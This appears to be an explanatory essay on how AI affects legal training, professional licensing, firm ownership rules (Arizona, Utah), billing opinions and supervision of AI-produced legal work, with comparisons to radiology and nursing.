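Students who used AI for the summary wrote summaries that were 50% to 70% better than those of students who didn't, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. They then wrote better client memos without AI and did no worse on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had expected them to do worse once they lost AI, because they would have thought less about the sources.

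In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says the AI group's later advantage disappears after adjusting for the quality of the students' summaries. He concludes that AI helped students understand the law and this understanding carried over. But students could consult their summaries while writing the client memo, so the AI group also had better notes. The multiple-choice questions are a better test of understanding because students answered them without notes, and those results showed only that AI did no harm.

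The students also used AI more carefully than a hurried associate might. They had instructions to upload the sources to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, check its summary against the sources and ask follow-up questions. Schwarcz says a different design might have produced the result he first expected.

The trial cannot show what happens over years of practice. It took about three hours, whereas an associate may work 2,000 hours a year. The students had also completed at least a year of law school, where they had learned to question a legal argument. Schwarcz believes people need those skills before they can use AI well, and he has no data on what happens if they learn both at once, so he still bans AI for his first-year students.

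Other evidence partly supports his caution. Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which workers who used AI gained fewer of the skills they needed to advance. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), Schwarcz, Das and colleagues argue that lawyers often struggle to understand AI's answers on complex or unfamiliar issues, and that juniors struggle most. Doctors call the worst outcome "never-skilling", in which trainees who rely on AI from the start never learn to do the work themselves.

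### Faster training

AI might instead train juniors more quickly. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active-learning class. The tutor made students work through the reasoning themselves. An associate's drafting tool normally does the reasoning for them, so a firm that wants the same benefit may need different software for training, or at least different rules for using the drafting tool.

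In Garicano and Rayo's model, shorter training hurts firms because they get fewer years of cheap work, but it helps juniors who still get a place. In the second row of the earlier table, the junior starts earning full pay after 2.6 years instead of five. If firms found another way to cover their costs, the profession could have more experts sooner, which would put downward pressure on experts' pay instead of raising it.

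Employers seem fairly optimistic. In a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, reported in McKinsey Quarterly, those who expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year outnumbered those who expected a decrease by nearly three to one. But a third of employers said AI had already reduced the basic tasks that juniors learn from. McKinsey sells advice on such changes, and hiring plans are weak evidence of the quality of training.

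Some employers are changing the junior job. Clayton Utz, for example, plans to take fewer graduates and give each one more experience of important work. Soundararajan, in *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job*, recommends redesigning junior roles so that AI supports learning. These are only plans, and a smaller intake would save a firm money even if the graduates learned no more. To test whether graduates learn more, a firm could have each year's trainees look for known errors in drafts without using AI, and compare how many they catch with how many earlier intakes caught at the same stage.

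## How professional self-regulation divides the gains

Professions write many of their own rules, so a profession that feared a shortage of seniors could require firms to train juniors. Professional self-regulation means that a profession's own bodies control entry, conduct, discipline and often the ownership of firms. For American lawyers, state supreme courts make the rules, mostly by adapting models from the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association of lawyers. When AI does routine work, these rules help determine whether the savings go to clients, partners, investors or the people who sign the work.

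### Two theories of licensing

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) that patients know far less than doctors about the treatment they are buying. Strict entry requirements give patients some assurance that anyone selling treatment is competent. Hayne Leland showed in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) how a market can fail without a minimum standard.

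Suppose there are equal numbers of weak, average and strong advisers, and clients cannot tell them apart.

| Adviser | Value of a job to the client | Least the adviser will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | $100 | $50 |
| Average | $200 | $160 |
| Strong | $300 | $240 |

Clients will pay only $200, the value of the typical job, so the strong advisers leave. The typical job is then worth $150, and the average advisers leave too. A licensing exam that only the weak advisers fail raises the value of the typical job to $250, and the strong and average advisers stay.

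But suppose the strong advisers write the exam and make it so hard that only they pass. Their price rises from $250 to $300, and their rent rises from $10 to $60 a job. Clients lose the average advisers, whose work was worth more than it cost. Leland warned that a profession setting its own standard may set it too high.

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman argued that licensing usually gives an occupation monopoly power, which its members use to raise their own incomes. He preferred certification, under which buyers can see who has passed a test but may still hire someone who has not.

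The evidence on wages partly supports Friedman. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger, 2013) surveyed American workers and found that those with licences earned about 18% more than similar workers without them. Certification made much less difference. Some of the 18% may reflect abilities the survey did not measure. *The New Closed Shop?* (Beth Redbird, 2017) found no wage gain from licensing. Kleiner and Krueger also found little relationship between licensing and the spread of wages. A licence may therefore raise lawyers' pay relative to paralegals' without narrowing the gap between associates and partners.

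Nurse practitioners provide a closer test of Autor's argument that AI could let less expert people do elite work. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner and colleagues, 2016) compared American states with different limits on what these nurses may do. Where only doctors could prescribe controlled drugs, nurse practitioners earned less, doctors earned more, and a routine check-up for a child cost 3% to 16% more. The stricter rules had no visible effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums. So when the law lets nurses do more, the pay gap between them and doctors seems to narrow and patients pay less.

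### A case for reforming the rules

Remus and Levy think that current rules on legal technology are bad but that abolishing professional regulation would be worse. Software, like lawyers, can make mistakes that clients cannot see. For example, people hiding a deal may use coded language, such as reporting that they bought two pounds of flounder at the fish market. Software trained on ordinary emails may miss the message and give no warning.

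Rules also protect people other than the client. Remus and Levy imagine software that perfectly predicts whether the tax authorities will audit a wealthy client's trust and whether the trust will survive. The client could use it to learn what they can get away with. A good lawyer might instead tell the client to stop, or suggest an arrangement that saves tax without defeating the law's purpose.

They propose a proportionality test, under which a service worse than a lawyer's may still be good enough for the task, given its lower price. They suggest that a simple will might pass this test and a child custody case might not. Suppose an AI system charges tenants $20 for a letter to their landlord, and a correct letter is worth $50 to a tenant who could never afford a lawyer. If one letter in 50 contains an error that costs the tenant $1,000, the average loss from errors is $20 per letter, and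 tenants still come out about $10 ahead on average. If one in 20 does, the average loss is $50, and tenants would be better off without the letter.

Remus and Levy's own example shows why someone has to check automated legal services. They praised DoNotPay, a free service that had won 160,000 of 250,000 parking-ticket cases, for giving people help they would never have got from a lawyer. The company later advertised a "robot lawyer", and in 2025 the Federal Trade Commission made it pay $193,000 over claims it had not tested.

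### Who may give advice

Rules on the unauthorized practice of law stop people without a licence from giving legal advice. Courts have applied them to software by asking whether the software is more like a clerk who writes down what the customer says or an adviser who helps choose the words. Remus and Levy consider this question unanswerable. In a 2011 Missouri case, LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, compared its website to a do-it-yourself divorce kit, but the judge noted that the company also promised customers "we'll prepare your legal documents".

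Whether a profession's rules let outsiders sell its services strongly affects who gains from AI. Suppose 1,000 tenants in a town need a legal letter. Of these, 200 would pay up to $300 and the rest up to $50, and AI lets the town's only law firm produce each letter for $5. The firm would make $45,000 by charging $50 and serving everyone, but $59,000 by charging $300 and serving only 200, so it charges $300 and 800 tenants go without. If a software company may sell the letters directly for $20, those 800 can get one and the other 200 save $280 each. The firm and any junior who used to write the letters lose that work.

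If several firms competed, the price would fall even under unauthorized practice of law (UPL) rules. The rules would then mainly require AI suppliers to sell through lawyers. They affect information less, since anyone can already ask a general chatbot about a lease.

State legislatures have begun to decide what chatbots may do. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000, but lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice, but does not ban the advice itself. New York's S7263, a bill introduced in 2025, went further by proposing to make chatbot operators liable for advice that would be illegal if an unlicensed person gave it, even if a disclaimer told users they were talking to a machine.

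Licensed professionals would gain most from the Illinois approach, because it keeps a rival service away from their clients. The California approach protects people from one kind of deception but leaves prices unchanged. Liability could favour large AI companies over small ones, because large companies can better afford insurance and lawsuits.

Other officials are looking for ways to permit more AI legal tools. In April 2026, a group advising Utah's supreme court discussed whether to write an exception for these tools into the rules or use a standing order, according to the agenda for its *Workgroup Meeting* (2026). Its *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026) from May record a briefing on efforts in Tennessee and New York to reform rules on the unauthorized practice of law.

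### Who may own a firm

ABA Model Rule 5.4 bars lawyers from sharing fees with non-lawyers or owning a law firm with them. Its supporters say it keeps investors from putting pressure on lawyers' judgment. The rule also reserves the profits for lawyers, in practice mostly equity partners. Remus and Levy note that the partnership structure of many law firms makes them slower to adopt technology, because partners have to pay for new systems out of their own income.

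AI makes outside money more useful to professional firms, since building a good system costs a lot before it earns anything. But letting outsiders buy shares in firms could benefit current partners at the expense of future ones. Suppose ten partners share $10m a year equally and sell 30% of the firm to an investor for $24m. Each receives $2.4m now and gives up $0.3m a year. Ignoring interest, a partner who retires in five years gains $0.9m. An associate who replaces that partner and stays for 20 years loses $6m and gets none of the sale price. The investor's money would have to raise profits by 43% for the new partner to earn as much as partners did before the sale.

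Some new firms, such as Crosby, already work around the rule by keeping their software in a separate company that investors can own.

### Arizona opens ownership

Arizona's supreme court voted unanimously on August 27, 2020 to abolish its version of Rule 5.4. Since January 2021 it has licensed "alternative business structures", firms in which non-lawyers may own a share or make decisions. The *Annual Report of the Committee on Alternative Business Structures* (2025) records 51 new licences in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, and no refusals. Of the new licensees, 47 were mainly law firms. At the end of 2024, 114 licences were active.

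KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, was among the best-known applicants. In January 2025, a committee recommended a licence for its legal arm on condition that the firm's compliance lawyer carry out audits twice a year, according to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2025-43* (2025). KPMG now offers businesses AI-supported legal services and competes with large law firms for routine corporate work. This competition could cut clients' bills and partners' profits.

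Most of the programme's growth has little to do with that kind of competition. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025), an interview with researchers who studied the reforms, says the main customers are individual consumers. It also reports that private equity and litigation funders increasingly own the firms, and that firms are concentrated in personal injury and mass claims. In these fields a firm can earn a lot by advertising for clients, whether or not AI makes the legal work cheaper.

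The evidence of harm is conflicting. The Stanford researchers found only two Arizona firms that had faced formal discipline. LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) describes a newspaper investigation that found accusations of harm or lawbreaking, including illegal robocalls, against more than a dozen licensees. At least half of the licensees did business in other states, and some worked more like call centres than law firms.

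Both findings could be right, because many badly treated clients never file a formal complaint. Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, told LawNext that she had seen no data on whether these firms harm clients more often than ordinary law firms do. That comparison, rather than a list of accusations against one kind of firm, would be the best test of the ownership rule.

Arizona has since tightened its rules without closing the programme. Since March 18, 2026, the Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2026-31* (2026) has required that a licence at least partly serve people in Arizona and that the firm's lawyers provide some legal services themselves. That June, the committee split over the applicant DMX Partners because some members doubted that it would improve access to legal help, according to the court's *Administrative Order No. 2026-98* (2026).

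Other states are divided. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that Arizona had approved more than 150 applications and Washington's supreme court had approved a pilot scheme, while California, Florida, Maryland and Texas had restricted their lawyers' dealings with such firms. Akers reports in *Tennessee Supreme Court denies private equity ownership of law firms* that on October 2 the court kept the state's ban but left room to revisit it. The law professors Edward Adams and John Matheson favor allowing nonlawyer ownership. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Adams & Matheson on Nonlawyer Ownership of Law Firms* (2026), they argue that competition from new kinds of firm, together with waivers of the rules on unauthorized practice of law, would help people who cannot now afford legal services.

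Arizona's annual report counts licences and disciplinary actions but gives no figures for fees, pay or junior hiring. The state has shown that investors will enter the legal market when the rules allow it, but it is still unknown whether their money narrows or widens pay gaps among lawyers.

### Utah's smaller experiment

Utah chose a "sandbox", which lets approved organisations test services that would otherwise break the rules. They can get a waiver of the ownership rule, the rules on unauthorised practice of law, or both. A company with both waivers could have outside investors and let software give legal advice. Under a standing order of the Utah Supreme Court (2020), the pilot began on August 14, 2020, and will expire after seven years unless the court renews it.

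The number of approved organisations fell from 39 in 2022 to 11 in April 2025, after regulators narrowed who could take part. LawNext reports only 20 complaints up to that month, and the Stanford researchers put the rate of harm at about one for every 5,869 services. As in Arizona, some harm probably led to no complaint.

Of the two states' programmes, only Utah's sandbox included non-profits focused on people with low incomes. The Stanford researchers take this as a sign that relaxing the rules on unauthorised practice of law matters for the poorest clients. But they say the sandbox has not attracted the kinds of technology regulators may have hoped for. A temporary permit in one small state may not justify the cost of building an AI legal service, particularly when the regulator can tighten the conditions.

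There is little evidence so far on whether the organisations got what they wanted. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports a July 2023 survey of 90 current, former, pending and rejected applicants, of whom only 35 replied. A committee was due to recommend permanent rules in the summer or autumn of 2026 (Stiles and Fredrickson, 2026, *Interim Report on Regulatory Reform Progress*). The sandbox currently operates within the Utah State Bar, the lawyers' own organisation, and is authorised to continue until August 2027.

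### What lawyers may charge

The ABA's ethics committee said in Formal Opinion 512, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (July 2024), that lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they actually spend, including time instructing the AI and checking its work. If a contract that used to take five hours at $400 an hour now takes 15 minutes of instructions and 45 minutes of checking, the bill falls from $2,000 to $400.

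The committee added that it may be unreasonable to keep charging the same flat fee if AI makes the work much faster. This could weaken the main protection that a fixed fee gives partners. Virginia's bar is more favourable to firms, stressing in Legal Ethics Opinion 1901 that time is only one factor in whether a fee is reasonable.

Opinion 512 also says that a firm should treat AI built into its ordinary office software as overhead, paid for out of its fees, unless the client has agreed otherwise. The firm may pass on the actual cost of an outside tool that charges for each use. It therefore has some reason to prefer suppliers that charge this way, even if a subscription would be cheaper overall.

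Clients gain most from these rules on paper, but the ABA's opinions are only advisory, and the committee did not cap hourly rates. A firm could raise its rate from $400 to $600 and still bill honestly for the hour. Large companies employ people to examine legal bills, but someone paying for a divorce cannot tell whether a draft took five hours or one. The rule therefore probably gives the least protection to individual clients like this, who need it most.

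A law firm has little reason to use AI if doing so means giving up $1,600 of a $2,000 bill, so sharing the saving with the client might leave both better off. At a flat fee of $1,200, the client would save $800 and the lawyer would earn three times as much per hour as before.

### Who must supervise and sign

The ABA lets lawyers delegate work to non-lawyers if they supervise it and remain responsible for the result. Applied to AI, the same rule lets a firm automate a task as long as a lawyer is responsible for it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they relied on fake court decisions that ChatGPT had generated.

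A required signature benefits whoever may provide it, so associates gain if any licensed lawyer may sign, and partners gain if only partners may. Remus and Levy argue that few lawyers understand the technology well enough to supervise it properly. If so, a signature identifies who is to blame for an error but may not prevent it.

England has been testing this arrangement since May 2025, when the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, a firm whose AI helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. Garfield does not suggest case law, because the risk of invented sources is high, and it takes no step without the client's approval. The SRA also checked how the firm handles confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

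Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access* lists the firm's prices as £2 for a polite reminder, £7.50 for a formal letter and £50 for the documents that start a claim. All three would cost £59.50 before court fees, or about 3% of a £2,000 debt. The service covers debts of up to £10,000, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The winner of an English small claim usually cannot recover a lawyer's fees from the loser, so without the service many creditors would have done the work themselves or given up. The gain therefore goes largely to clients, and few junior solicitors lose work.

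How much the solicitors earn depends on how closely they have to check each claim. If the fee is £50 a claim and each review takes ten minutes, a solicitor can handle six an hour and bring in £300. If each takes 30 minutes, the solicitor brings in £100 an hour, which also has to cover software and insurance. Once regulators trust the system enough to accept checks on a sample, one solicitor could answer for thousands of claims, and the owners would keep more of the fee.

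The SRA said that Garfield would probably be the first of many such firms, and the International Bar Association's *Future of law* also discusses a newer one, LawFairy. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, welcomed Garfield's authorisation as a milestone but called for safeguards (Law Society of Ireland, *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law*, 2025). Garfield is one firm doing one narrow kind of work, so its success would be little evidence of how AI would perform in a contested divorce.

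### Radiology and the value of a signature

AI can read many radiology scans well, but a licensed doctor normally still signs the report. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025) counts more than 700 radiology models that American regulators have cleared. Yet in 2025, training programmes offered a record 1,208 places, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over that decade, so the real increase was only about 9%.

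Requiring a doctor's signature on every scan protects the first reading but not a second, as a Swedish trial shows. Breast scans in Sweden normally go to two radiologists. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to this system or to one in which AI sorted the scans and most went to a single radiologist. The AI group had 44% fewer readings, about 1.2 per woman instead of 2.1, and its radiologists found slightly more cancers. As long as a doctor had to read every scan, the number could not fall much further. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each scan, the same rule would leave almost no readings to cut.

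But the licence does not guarantee work for every radiologist. If AI helped each doctor sign twice as many reports, a hospital could need half as many doctors if nothing else changed. Mousa, however, cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, it would save 18% of their working hours, and a 22% rise in total work would use up the saving. Demand for scans has been growing, partly because people are living longer.

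The signing rule was also much the same in 2015, so it cannot by itself explain why employment or pay has risen since. It probably explains why software that saves doctors time has not replaced them. Growing demand better explains why hospitals want more doctors, and the limited number of training places helps keep their pay high. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing places that allow AI to clear normal scans alone with places that do not.

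Lawyers have a weaker version of this protection. Only a lawyer may represent someone else in court, but a company can use AI to review its own contracts without a lawyer's approval. If radiology is a guide, AI will hurt lawyers' pay less where the law requires their approval than where clients used to buy it by choice.

### When senior members write the rules

Professionals who make the rules often have money at stake. The newspaper investigation found that several members of the Arizona committee that advises on licences also earn money by counselling applicants. An ethics expert told its reporter that those members should step down. Remus and Levy say that prosecutions for unauthorized practice often look like attempts to protect lawyers' monopoly.

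North Carolina's dental board is a clearer example. Practising dentists held most of its seats, and it sent at least 47 letters telling people without a dental licence to stop selling teeth whitening or warning that it was a crime. In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that such a board can face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises it.

But senior lawyers' interests differ. Partners at large firms could profit from selling shares to investors, while lawyers in small practices might face new competitors. Outsiders also take sides. In Colorado, the Chamber of Commerce and the state's trial lawyers, often opponents in court, both support a bill to keep out firms with non-lawyer owners.

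Defenders of self-regulation reply that outsiders know less about the work. A civil servant may not notice that a contract omits a clause any commercial lawyer would expect, and could approve a dangerous service or ban a good one. Practitioners also hear about misconduct before anyone else. But AI weakens this argument, because judging an AI system requires technical knowledge that most senior lawyers lack. Remus and Levy recommend regulators made up mainly, but not entirely, of lawyers, and say those lawyers need to learn more about technology.

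Independent oversight does not help much without staff. Arizona's programme had a team of three in 2024, plus some part-time help, and the State Bar investigated complaints. Chief Justice Ann Timmer told the newspaper it was unrealistic to monitor firms all the time: "We don't have the capacity to do that."

### Choices open to professional bodies

The table gives the likely effects of four reforms. Only the first has good evidence on pay, and that comes from nursing.

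| Reform | Juniors | Top earners | Clients | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited licences for routine work | Paralegals gain, new lawyers face more competition | Little change | Lower prices | Depends on where the licence stops |
| Opening ownership | Smaller share of future profits | Current owners gain from selling | Gain if new firms compete on price | Risk of pressure from investors |
| A duty to train | More places | Lower profits at first | May pay more now | Better in the long run |
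| Disclosure of AI savings | May lose billed hours | Lose on routine work | Gain, especially small clients | Little direct effect |

Limited licences let people with less training do certain kinds of work. Arizona licenses legal paraprofessionals and has pilot schemes for advocates in housing and domestic violence, and Utah licenses paralegal practitioners. AI could make such roles safer and more productive by helping with tasks that require wider legal knowledge. This reform would do most to help people outside the professions earn more as skill barriers fall. It would mainly reduce the earnings of lawyers who do routine work for individuals. They already earn less than lawyers at large firms, so the pay gap among lawyers could grow.

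Opening ownership could help clients most if regulators judged new firms by their prices and results. They could also require the new firms to report complaints and fees in the same form as ordinary law firms, which would supply the comparison missing in Arizona. To protect juniors, a firm that sold shares could put part of the money into a fund for future partners, though current partners would have little reason to do this voluntarily.

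Requiring every firm to train associates would address the problem of poaching, because a firm that lost an associate could more easily hire another. Regulators could set a minimum ratio of trainees to partners, or charge a levy on firms that train nobody, including partner-only firms such as Pierson Ferdinand. But a firm could meet a quota with trainees who mostly watch an AI system work. A test of what trainees can do without AI would be harder to evade.

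Disclosure would be the simplest reform to introduce. A bill could state which tasks AI did and how long a lawyer spent checking them. Large clients have started to ask for this already, so a rule would matter most to individuals and small businesses. An estimate of the hours saved would be less reliable, because nobody knows exactly how long the work would have taken without AI, and firms would have a reason to underestimate. Publishing typical prices for standard work would avoid the guesswork and let a client compare a lawyer's $2,000 contract with a $500 one.
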